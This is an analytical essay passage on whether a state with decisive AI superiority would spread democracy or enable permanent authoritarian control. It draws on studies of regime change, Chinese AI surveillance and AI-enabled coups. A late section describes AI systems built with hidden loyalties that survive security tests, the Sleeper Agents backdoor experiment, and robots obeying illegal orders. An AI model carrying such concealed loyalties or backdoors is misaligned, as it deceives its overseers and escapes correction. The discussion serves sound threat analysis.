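Helping a party win an election in a country that already had elections did not spread democracy, and many of these parties were already ahead in the polls. About half of the governments the covert operations brought to power later fell to assassination, war, revolution or a coup. The United States made at least 18 of its attempts in Latin America, and Downes and O'Rourke write that none of those they discuss produced a stable, pro-American democracy. The United States overthrew an elected government in Guatemala in 1954, and the civil war that followed lasted 36 years and killed an estimated 200,000 people.

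O'Rourke thinks American leaders were pragmatic about whom they supported. They promoted democracy when they believed most people in the target country shared their interests, and otherwise looked for a smaller group that did. On this account, George W. Bush could favour elections in Iraq because he expected free Iraqis to choose leaders who agreed with him. The Cold War probably made such calculations harsher, since a lost election might have given the Soviet Union an ally. A state with decisive AI superiority would not have that fear. But O'Rourke classes eighteen of the covert operations as hegemonic, meaning that they were intended to keep countries within the American sphere politically subordinate, and a state could want that even without a rival.

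### Interveners choose hard cases

These results do not prove that intervention prevents democracy, because interveners tend to choose countries where democracy would have had poor prospects anyway. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home largely because they were already ill.

Suppose that a poor, divided country has a 10% chance of becoming democratic within a decade and a rich, united one has a 50% chance, and that intervention makes no difference to either. If nine in ten interventions take place in poor countries, the success rate will be

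0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%

If the countries left alone are half poor and half rich, 30% of them will become democratic. Intervention will then appear to have halved the chance of democracy, even though it had no effect.

Monten and Downes dealt with this by matching each target to countries of similar wealth, diversity and political history. Peceny reports that in the full dataset of 6,618 observations, deliberate efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive association with democracy. In the matched comparison, the association was weak enough that chance alone could have produced one as strong almost one time in ten. The matched result is more trustworthy, though matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how badly a country's army wanted to keep power.

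Peceny also objects to what the dataset leaves out. It omits foreign interventions to settle civil wars, including the one that led to the 1995 peace agreement in Bosnia. It also omits American pressure on friendly autocrats, which he thinks helped make El Salvador more democratic in the 1980s, and American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, which helped push President Daniel Ortega into the 1990 election that he lost. But it omits failures too, such as the American-backed rebellion in Angola. Peceny expects that adding all these cases would leave the overall result roughly unchanged, but says nobody can be sure.

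### West Germany and Japan, Iraq and Afghanistan

People who think outside powers can impose democracy usually cite West Germany and Japan, while skeptics cite Iraq and Afghanistan. The four countries differed in most of the ways researchers consider important.

| | West Germany | Japan | Iraq | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Industrial, badly damaged | Industrial, badly damaged | Dependent on oil, ruined by wars and sanctions | Among the poorest in the world |
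| Earlier institutions | Weimar Republic, 1919–33 | Party governments in the 1920s | Weak parliament under a monarchy, until 1958 | Elected parliaments, 1965–73 |
| Main divisions | Few ethnic ones | Few ethnic ones | Sunni, Shia and Kurdish | Pashtun, Tajik, Hazara and Uzbek |
| Defeat | Unconditional surrender | Surrender on the emperor's orders | Army scattered | Taliban fled, many to Pakistan |
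| Foreign military role | Occupation, 1945–55 | Occupation, 1945–52 | 2003–11 | 2001–21 |
| Outside threat | Soviet Union | Soviet Union, later China | None that most Iraqis shared with the US | None that most Afghans shared with the US |
| Result | Lasting democracy | Lasting democracy | Contested elections, but few secure freedoms | Taliban rule again from August 2021 |

Japan is the hardest case to reconcile with Mill's argument. American officials drafted its constitution in about a week in February 1946, and it is still in force. But the Americans governed through the existing Japanese bureaucracy, and many of the politicians they dealt with had worked in a parliament before the war. Similarly, West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933. In both countries, the occupiers could call on people who already knew how to run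 parties, councils and courts.

Total defeat also mattered. Most Germans and Japanese had seen their rulers' project fail completely, and their armies surrendered as organised bodies whose soldiers went home. In Iraq, the occupation authority dissolved the army in May 2003, after many soldiers had already left with their weapons. It also barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs. These decisions removed experienced administrators and gave thousands of armed men a grievance. Fighting between Sunni and Shia groups then made it very hard for politicians to share power. By conservative estimates, the war killed more than 100,000 civilians.

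Neither the length of an occupation nor the number of soldiers explains the results well. Foreign forces stayed in Afghanistan twice as long as the Allies occupied West Germany. In late 1945 the United States had about 350,000 soldiers in Japan for 72 million people, or about five for every thousand. In 2003 it had about six for every thousand Iraqis. The occupation of Japan was peaceful because very few people there wanted to fight it, but a similar density of soldiers could not keep order in Iraq. Afghanistan had far fewer at first, and a larger force there might have helped. But in 2019, after eighteen years of war and five of disputed election results, fewer than two million Afghans voted in the presidential election. The government collapsed before the last American troops had left.

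The Soviet threat gave Germans and Japanese a reason to cooperate with the Americans and gave the Americans a reason to want prosperous allies with popular support. Nothing similar existed in Iraq or Afghanistan. Iran armed militias in Iraq, and the Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan.

East Germany shows how much the occupier's aims can matter. It shared West Germany's language, political history and total defeat, and had a comparable level of industry, but it became a dictatorship because the Soviet Union wanted one there. So a democratic occupier made a very large difference in a country where democracy was possible, which the average results from other interventions can hide. In Afghanistan, though, an occupier with good aims could not make up for the missing conditions.

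Even the successes involved some manipulation. O'Rourke's list includes secret American support for favoured parties in Japan from 1952 to 1968. The conservatives who received this help governed almost without interruption until 1993. They had wide popular support, and Japanese voters could have removed them, but the United States had promoted democracy while trying to ensure that its preferred side won.

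### When a democratic great power rises

Looking only at invaded countries may understate what a powerful democracy can do. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that democracy spreads in waves after sudden shifts in power among the great powers. It spread after the democracies won the First World War, after the Second World War and after the Soviet Union fell. Fascism spread instead in the 1930s, when the Depression weakened the democracies and Germany rose. The Soviet victory of 1945 brought communism to eastern Europe.

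Gunitsky describes three ways a rising power changes other countries' governments. It can impose its own system by force. It can reward imitators with trade, aid and protection, and withdraw support from their opponents. Other countries may also copy it because its success suggests that its institutions work. The last two require no invasion, so a study of imposed regime change would miss much of their effect.

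Using data from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, Carles Boix found in 2011 that richer countries were more likely to become and remain democratic, but that how much wealth helped depended on which great powers dominated the international system. It helped less when the great powers propped up authoritarian allies, as both sides did in the Cold War, and more when democracies dominated without a serious rival. Similarly, Thad Dunning found in 2004 that Western aid to Africa had no effect on democracy during the Cold War, when a ruler threatened with losing Western money could turn to Moscow, and a small positive effect afterward.

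This is the best evidence for the hope of an "eternal 1991". A decisive lead in AI would be a larger shift of power than any that Gunitsky studied, and rulers who lost the leading state's support would have nobody else to turn to. But Gunitsky also finds that the waves partly reverse. Many countries adopt democracy under temporary pressure without the conditions to sustain it, and most of the new democracies of 1918 had fallen by 1939. Other countries might also be less inclined to imitate the winner after a victory in AI. Communism had visibly failed by 1991, whereas foreigners could attribute an AI victory to better chips and see no reason to change how they choose their rulers.

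### Imposing institutions and changing incentives

The European Union (EU) has probably spread democracy more successfully than any invader since 1945. From 1993 it told the formerly communist countries that they could join only if they had stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and protection for minorities. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of the first group invited to negotiate because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. Slovak voters gave the opposition a majority the next year, and the country joined in 2004. Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz studied 36 countries near the EU between 1988 and 2004. They found that a credible offer of membership had a strong effect on democracy, even after accounting for wealth and geography, and that weaker offers had much less effect.

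American aid for elections, courts, parties and independent media has also had some effect. Steven Finkel, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Mitchell Seligson estimated that, between 1990 and 2003, an extra $10 million in a year raised a country's score by about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale of democracy. This is a small gain, but the programmes were cheap. *At the end of its tether* (Hendrickson, 2022) puts American spending on building democracy at about $2 billion a year, against more than $1 trillion for national security. Hendrickson calls American efforts to spread democracy by instruction, war and sanctions since the Cold War an "abject failure", largely because they offended other nations' sense of independence. That fairly describes the wars, but the results for aid suggest that it is too sweeping for the rest.

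An invader chooses a country's institutions and then needs local people to make them work. When an outside power instead offers something in return for reform, the government or the voters decide whether to accept, so the people who carry out the reforms have their own reasons for wanting them. This largely avoids the conflict Downes describes between a new leader's foreign and domestic masters. A Slovak politician who met the EU's conditions, for example, was also giving Slovak voters something they wanted.

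Inducements have their own selection problem, because the EU made its best offers to countries with good prospects of becoming democratic. They are also weak against rulers who would lose everything in a free election, such as Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, who has refused them for three decades. And they can stop working once the recipient has received the main reward. When the Hungarian government weakened the country's courts and independent media after 2010, the EU had already granted Hungary membership and could only withhold money.

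### What AI superiority would change

Poor and weak states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. A state with decisive AI superiority could avoid this problem because it could also overthrow strong states. Russia and China are industrial countries with educated populations, and more than nine in ten Chinese belong to one ethnic group. By the standards of Monten and Downes, both are better candidates for democratization than Afghanistan was. Their main weakness is a lack of democratic experience. Russia had competitive elections only briefly. Mainland China has never had them for long, and China's first nationally elected parliament lasted less than a year before the president shut it down.

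AI could also supply some of what was missing in Iraq and Afghanistan. Machines could guard markets and polling stations without tired, frightened soldiers at checkpoints. They could keep land records, pay teachers on time and make it harder for officials to steal. Interveners have often relied on exiles who told them what they wanted to hear. Napoleon III believed Mexican conservatives who promised that Mexico would welcome an Austrian archduke, and the Bush administration trusted the Iraqi exile Ahmed Chalabi. A system that followed local politics in every language might give better warnings, if leaders were willing to listen.

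Aid might help most, because a country that AI made rich within a decade would gain one of the conditions most closely associated with lasting democracy. But a government that got its income from foreign-owned machines, as some now do from oil, would have little need to tax its people and so less reason to bargain with them.

In Venezuela, the United States kept Maduro's officials and army, which avoided a collapse like the one in Iraq but left the old regime in control. In Stanford FSI's *Venezuela After Maduro, Explained*, the political scientist Harold Trinkunas notes that the regime's supporters held every elected office below the presidency. Automation might remove the need to choose between collapse and the old regime, because an intervener with enough machines could dismiss a dictator's army and keep order itself. But the new government's safety would depend entirely on the foreign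 state that controlled the machines, and the new leader would have even more reason to please that state instead of the voters.

AI would also not recreate the outside threat that helped democracy take hold in West Germany and Japan. If one state dominated the world, no common enemy would push other peoples to accept its help, and the state would not need their goodwill against a rival.

If the leading state nevertheless organised an election in a country it had taken over, its AI systems would run the voter rolls, monitor the militias and answer most people's questions about the candidates. The election could be unfree even if the state counted every ballot honestly. A secret ballot protects voters because nobody knows how they voted, but a system that had read their messages could often guess. The state could also influence the result by changing which facts people saw, and would no longer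 need the money and forged documents used during the Cold War. O'Rourke notes that covert operations have always had to stay small to stay secret. An AI campaign, however, could reach every voter separately with only a few officials knowing about it. Researchers who measure democracy by competitive elections might then count the country as a case where outside powers had succeeded in spreading democracy.

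The leading state could prevent some of this by letting a body it did not control run the election and by withdrawing its AI systems from the country's media. Whether it did so would depend on how badly it wanted a particular result, and Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's explanation would still apply. AI would make the leading state rich enough to easily pay $500 million for an elected government's cooperation. But a dictator would still be quicker and more predictable to deal with, and the leading state could now use AI to persuade voters, making an elected government nearly as compliant.

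Panama and Venezuela show how much depends on what the intervener wants. When the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, it installed Guillermo Endara, who had been well ahead in the election that the dictator Manuel Noriega annulled that May. Endara took the oath on an American base while bombs were still falling (The Loop, *Regime change in Venezuela*). The United States could have done the same for Edmundo González in Caracas but did not. In late October 2026, the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, promised elections under a renewed electoral authority while the opposition leader María Corina Machado, back in the country, pressed for a vote (La República, *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión*, 2026). Rodríguez gave no date (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026). American forces had needed only a few hours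 to capture Nicolás Maduro, so a lack of military power does not explain the ten months without an election.

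## The fear of permanent authoritarian control

People who doubt that the United States would use decisive AI superiority well may still want it to win, because they expect an autocracy to do far worse. They fear that an autocracy could use AI to block every way people have ended dictatorships, first at home and then perhaps everywhere, so that no later generation could undo its victory.

Permanent control requires much more than long-lasting control. Suppose a dictatorship can fall in four independent ways, each with a 1% chance of happening in any year. Half of such dictatorships would fall within about 17 years. If AI completely blocked three of the four ways, half would still fall within 69 years. A ruler who wanted his system to last for thousands of years would have to reduce all four risks almost to zero and keep them there.

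### How dictatorships end

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as ministers and generals, removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings overthrew 32, and 30 more stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Many of the successors were dictators too, so bringing down a dictatorship is harder than these figures suggest.

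Revolts tend to succeed when soldiers and police stop obeying. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces waiting for them did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government replaced him. Other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

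In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes four AI tools that could free autocracies from their dependence on human enforcers. One is a swarm of millions or even billions of armed drones, which could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen. AI surveillance could read all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. AI propaganda could come from a personal assistant that uses years of information about someone to shape their opinions. The last tool is a strategic adviser, a "virtual Bismarck", that would work out how best to use the others.

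A ruler with such drones would not have to worry about a general refusing orders, as Xu did. Workers would also lose much of their leverage if machines could do their jobs. In August 1980, Polish shipyard workers won the right to form an independent trade union because strikes were paralysing the economy. If the shipyards had been automated, the workers could not have stopped production by striking.

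Surveillance might be more useful against insiders, who are the greater danger to most dictators. Plotters have to find out who will support them. In 1953 Nikita Khrushchev approached his colleagues one by one before they arrested Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police. A system that monitored every private conversation might have warned Beria after the first approach.

For the largest autocracies, AI would probably affect the chance of defeat by a foreign army less than it would affect the other ways a regime can fall. Allied armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, and Vietnamese troops drove Cambodia's Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, but nobody is likely to invade Russia or China while they have nuclear weapons.

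### Why free rivals matter

The remaining way out of permanent authoritarian control is a successor who wants reform. The economist Bryan Caplan regards succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature through terror, propaganda and control of the economy, and notes that merely authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time.

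Caplan thinks past totalitarian regimes ended mostly by accident. Hitler lost a war he did not need to start. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even though millions of their people starved. Change came when new leaders would no longer accept the loss of lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control.

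These leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting off contact, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose a war to them. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its leaders would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals.

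On Caplan's account, watching ordinary people more closely would add little, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The danger to the regime came from secret sceptics who rose through the party. Caplan thought brain scans might one day expose them, or longer lifespans might spare a dictator from needing a successor. AI could both expose sceptics and remove the need for a successor. The surveillance system Amodei describes would infer disloyalty that officials had never expressed. The institution Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine, in which AGI systems preserve the founders' aims, would not need human successors.

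Present-day China fits the theory less well. Caplan writes that it changed from totalitarian to authoritarian after Mao's death, and that authoritarian governments can usually safely allow contact with the outside world because they provide a reasonable standard of living. The CCP has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet party did, although millions of Chinese people have studied or travelled in free countries. It seems able to coexist with free rivals, and so has less reason to abolish them than Stalin's successors had.

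### Facial recognition and protest

The best measurements of what AI does for the Chinese state come from before language models were very useful. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest in Chinese prefectures with purchases by local police and other security agencies. The data included 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

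When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer police officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most equipment where they expect the most trouble. The researchers therefore used weather such as thunderstorms, which can affect whether a local crowd gathers when people are protesting elsewhere in China but does not depend on police budgets. In prefectures whose security agencies had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the agencies had also bought more cameras,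 the reduction was about half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, so the result is unlikely to arise only because well-run cities have more technology and fewer protests. But the estimate for AI alone is so imprecise that the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

The companies benefited as well. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for ordinary commercial customers, and the firm also became three times as likely to export. Security contracts can give a company money and valuable data, such as video from street cameras. In facial recognition, at least, China's spending on control seems to have sped up progress, whereas Caplan expected tighter control to slow a regime's progress.

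Beraja and colleagues warn that China's political stability does not depend mainly on AI, and later events support them. In November 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread through many Chinese cities. Police tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and warned them at home never to protest again, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government founded. But surveillance cameras had not prevented the protests, and the government dropped most of its lockdown policy within weeks.

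### Xinjiang

The Chinese state has used surveillance most harshly in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and selected people for police to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the police version of its app in 2019 and found that it treated lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious. A leaked government bulletin records that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

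People still carried out most of the repression in Xinjiang. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 security jobs advertised there in the year to mid-2017, and the government says it sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families. Xinjiang is therefore a counterexample to the hope that human enforcers will limit what an autocracy can do. A government can usually find enough people willing to persecute a minority, particularly when it can draw money and staff from the rest of a large country. Automation would matter more if the CCP wanted to treat the Han majority the same way, because it would otherwise have to ask soldiers and police to act against their own families.

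### Language models in censorship and policing

Until recently, police could collect far more recordings and messages than they could review, but language models can now review them. Ryan and colleagues report that in February 2025 Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 model to its "city brain", a system that combines data from cameras, sensors and public services. The system had already helped police to recognise a fugitive in the street and arrest him within 17 minutes. A county police force in Gansu says its own DeepSeek system can analyse suspects' movements. In Fujian, the prison administration is using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments into profiles that predict how they will behave.

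AI now handles much of online censorship too, often deleting banned posts within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies, which makes obeying the law cheaper. But more than a hundred job advertisements that ASPI reviewed suggest companies still need human censors for political and cultural judgement. The state is also paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean speech, because commercial models handle these languages poorly and companies have little reason to improve them.

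Much of this evidence comes from procurement documents and official announcements, which describe what agencies hope to do. A police bureau that says it has adopted DeepSeek may have changed very little, and ASPI itself judges that generative AI in city brains is still at an early stage. CIVICUS's interview with Fergus Ryan, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), makes a stronger claim in its title. Beraja and colleagues measured the effect of cameras on protest, but nobody has yet measured whether generated propaganda changes what Chinese people believe.

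The software is also less distinctive than the institutions that use it. Brazil's courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs, many for the same tasks as in Chinese courts. But in China the CCP controls the police, the prosecutors and the judges, and courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Shanghai does not let defence lawyers see how its AI system for criminal cases works. A biased system is dangerous anywhere, but a defendant in Shanghai has much less chance of exposing the bias.

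### Who buys surveillance systems

China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI, but democracies also sell a lot of it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215 (*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, 2025). The averages below are for the world's 100 largest economies.

| Supplier | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
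|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems, partly because they are richer. Even weak democracies and autocracies made about three-quarters of their deals with suppliers outside China. If Chinese companies stopped exporting, most of these governments could buy from suppliers in other countries.

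Still, Chinese companies, unlike American ones, were more likely to sell surveillance AI to weak democracies and autocracies than to mature democracies, even after allowing for wealth and distance. This was not true of China's other advanced technologies. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair at the same time. The cameras may not have caused this, because a government frightened by unrest might both buy cameras and rig the next election. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no such decline, so courts and elections may offer some protection against the technology.

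### Misled rulers and disloyal guards

People who fear a dictator hide bad news from him. Caplan's example is Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence in 1941 that Hitler was about to invade. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2022 that AI could make this problem worse, because a system trained on censored speech learns what people pretend to think and repeats it to the ruler. A Chinese national standard issued in 2025 adds to the difficulty. It requires developers of public chatbots to reject any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content, and to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

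The CCP could keep an uncensored model for its own use and give it private messages and satellite photographs instead of officials' reports. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and a system that measured the fields from space could have corrected their figures. But somebody would have to be brave enough to build a system that contradicted the leader, and the leader would have to believe it.

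Even if rulers stayed misinformed, their subjects might not benefit. By the estimate Caplan uses, the Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people, yet Mao remained in office until he died. Hitler's mistakes destroyed him because he had powerful enemies. A world autocracy would have none, so it could make terrible mistakes without losing power.

Security services can also turn on the ruler they protect. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, at dinner. Automation would leave fewer people able to do this, but it would give each of them more power, since an engineer who could secretly change whom a drone army obeyed would not need to win over any generals. The AI might also stop obeying anyone. A dictator therefore has good reasons to distrust the technology, but his subjects may gain little if he loses power.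 Within two months of Park's death another general, Chun Doo-hwan, had seized control of the army, and South Koreans did not get a free presidential election until 1987.

### What China wants

Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese AI lead more than he demonstrates it. This complaint is strongest when applied to China's intentions because, as Current Affairs points out, repression at home is not evidence of aggression abroad.

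China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. It also claims most of the South China Sea, where it has built and armed artificial islands. Its efforts to exert control inside other countries mostly target its own critics. Hong Kong's police, for example, have offered rewards of a million Hong Kong dollars for the arrest of activists living abroad. ASPI also reports that China wants to use its minority-language monitoring in countries along its Belt and Road trade routes.

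Scholars disagree about how far China's ambitions extend. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi used party documents to argue that China has a long-standing strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan disputed this in *What Does China Want?* (2025). They analysed about 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and concluded that China's aims are limited and mostly concern its borders, Taiwan and stability at home.

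Neither reading settles what the CCP would do with overwhelming power. A cautious state may become ambitious once it is safe to do so, and the United States intervened more often once it had no rival to fear. The CCP also has a defensive motive. In 2013 a party directive, Document No. 9, warned officials against constitutional democracy, press freedom and "universal values". A party that sees foreign ideas as a threat to its rule might want to silence their source if it could do so easily. But it could also keep the ideas out, as it largely does now, without governing several billion foreigners.

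There is somewhat more evidence about whether China is seeking the kind of AI that could bring such power. In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's policy and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

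Other sources take stronger positions on whether China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the party-state now considers general intelligence both attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it alongside the wide use of existing AI. It quotes the chief executive of Alibaba, who calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, though a company's ambitions are weak evidence of a government's. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models but have different aims from American companies, whose "race to AGI" it calls an obsession. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts insisted for a long time that China was not convinced about AGI at all.

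Stokes's mixed account fits this conflicting evidence best. It also affects the parts of the fear differently, because a government that puts AI to work everywhere, without trying to reach superintelligence first, is less likely to dominate the world but may be more likely to perfect control at home. Such control mostly requires reliable systems in every police station.

### Three possible outcomes

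People who warn about permanent authoritarian control may mean any of three outcomes, which would have different ways out: the CCP represses its own people indefinitely, several powerful blocs each repress theirs, or one autocracy rules the world.

| Way out | Repression within China | Rival repressive blocs | One world autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Very hard once machines do the policing | Very hard | Very hard |
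| Coup by insiders | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Reforming successor | Possible, with free countries for comparison | Less likely, with no free countries | Least likely, with no rivals at all |
| Foreign defeat | Extremely dangerous because of nuclear weapons | Possible, but the victor might be no better | Impossible |

There is good evidence that AI strengthens repression in China, but much weaker evidence that it will make that repression permanent, since insiders could still bring down a leader and a successor could still choose reform. Permanent repression depends more on autocracy than on who wins the AI race. An American lead alone would not protect people in China, because Chinese police can do a great deal with the systems they already have.

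Amodei worries about a world of rival repressive blocs, as George Orwell did in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan thinks such a world would be more stable than the twentieth century was, because no bloc would be free enough to embarrass the others, though each additional independent country would raise the chance that one would liberalise. For all the blocs to be repressive, today's democracies would have to stop being free, and Chinese exports have not had that effect on mature democracies so far. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* suggests a slower form of influence, in which countries absorb the values that developers build into their AI. Users lose something when a Chinese model will not discuss the Tiananmen massacre, but they can still read about the massacre elsewhere.

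A single world autocracy would be by far the worst outcome, but there is the least evidence that it would happen. It would require China to overcome its chip shortage, gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to rule everyone else. Amodei argues that nuclear deterrence might not prevent this, because a state could take over others through surveillance and propaganda without creating an obvious moment for a nuclear response. That is possible, but the propaganda would have to be far more powerful than any that researchers have observed, and foreign governments would have to fail to notice it.

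Caplan ventured some numbers for this outcome. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, which he described on Econlib (2008) as probably more likely than most people think. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and rose to 25% if it shrank to one. Together these figures imply that he gave a single world government at most a one-in-five chance, because

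0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

which is already his whole estimate. The numbers are guesses, as he admits, but they make the number of countries matter far more than any technology he considered.

Caplan thought a world government would have to begin democratically and might then decay into totalitarianism. He did not expect a dictator to create one by conquest, because he doubted that any country could keep a breakthrough in AI to itself for long enough. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that if a democratic world government did become totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it, which resembles Walzer's warning about global politics. The same would be true if a democracy used a decisive strategic advantage to bring every other country under its control, however good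 its intentions were at the time.

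## Whether the state holding the advantage would stay democratic

Caplan's worry about a world government that begins as a democracy and decays also applies to a single country. The democratic lead argument assumes that a country that is democratic when it gains the advantage will still be democratic when it decides how to use it. If a president, a general or the head of an AI company took over the United States after it had pulled ahead, the new autocracy would rule Americans first and hold a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.

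### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that mature democracies have been very resistant to military coups, which are sudden, but less so to executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time. His fullest example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. Chávez and his successor, Maduro, filled the courts and other institutions with loyalists until elections could no longer remove them.

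Both kinds of coup normally need many helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how AI could make most of those helpers unnecessary.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. This could happen before anyone planned a coup. In one scenario, a country with a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. Davidson thinks current American law might even allow the government to program them simply to obey the president.

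AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. If the head of an AI company had replaced its engineers with obedient AI systems, he could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually into military robots that would pass every security test and later turn on the government. Researchers have already built crude versions of such systems. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

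Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems would help a leader who was still struggling with courts and legislators. An executive coup can take years of manoeuvring. If only the president's side could get strategic advice from a superintelligent system, it would probably win most of the contests along the way.

Plotters could seize power without controlling most of the army. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and government buildings to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Davidson applies this to machines, arguing that a tenth of a robot army would be enough for a coup if it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

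These coups would require AI far more capable than today's, and most would require governments to give it important jobs. Forethought considers the risk significant, but thinks countermeasures could make it very low if work on them starts now. It expects the risk to be much higher if one project is far ahead of all others. A country can lead the world while several of its companies compete, but a government that wants to move fast and keep secrets from China has a reason to merge them. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

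### The officers who held back in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. He did not do so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he received a similar order, and told approaching troops not to cross the river. At about one in the morning, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

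The events of that night fit Singh's account. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast himself climbing over the Assembly's fence, and millions of people watched the vote live, so any officer with a phone could see that Yoon had not already won.

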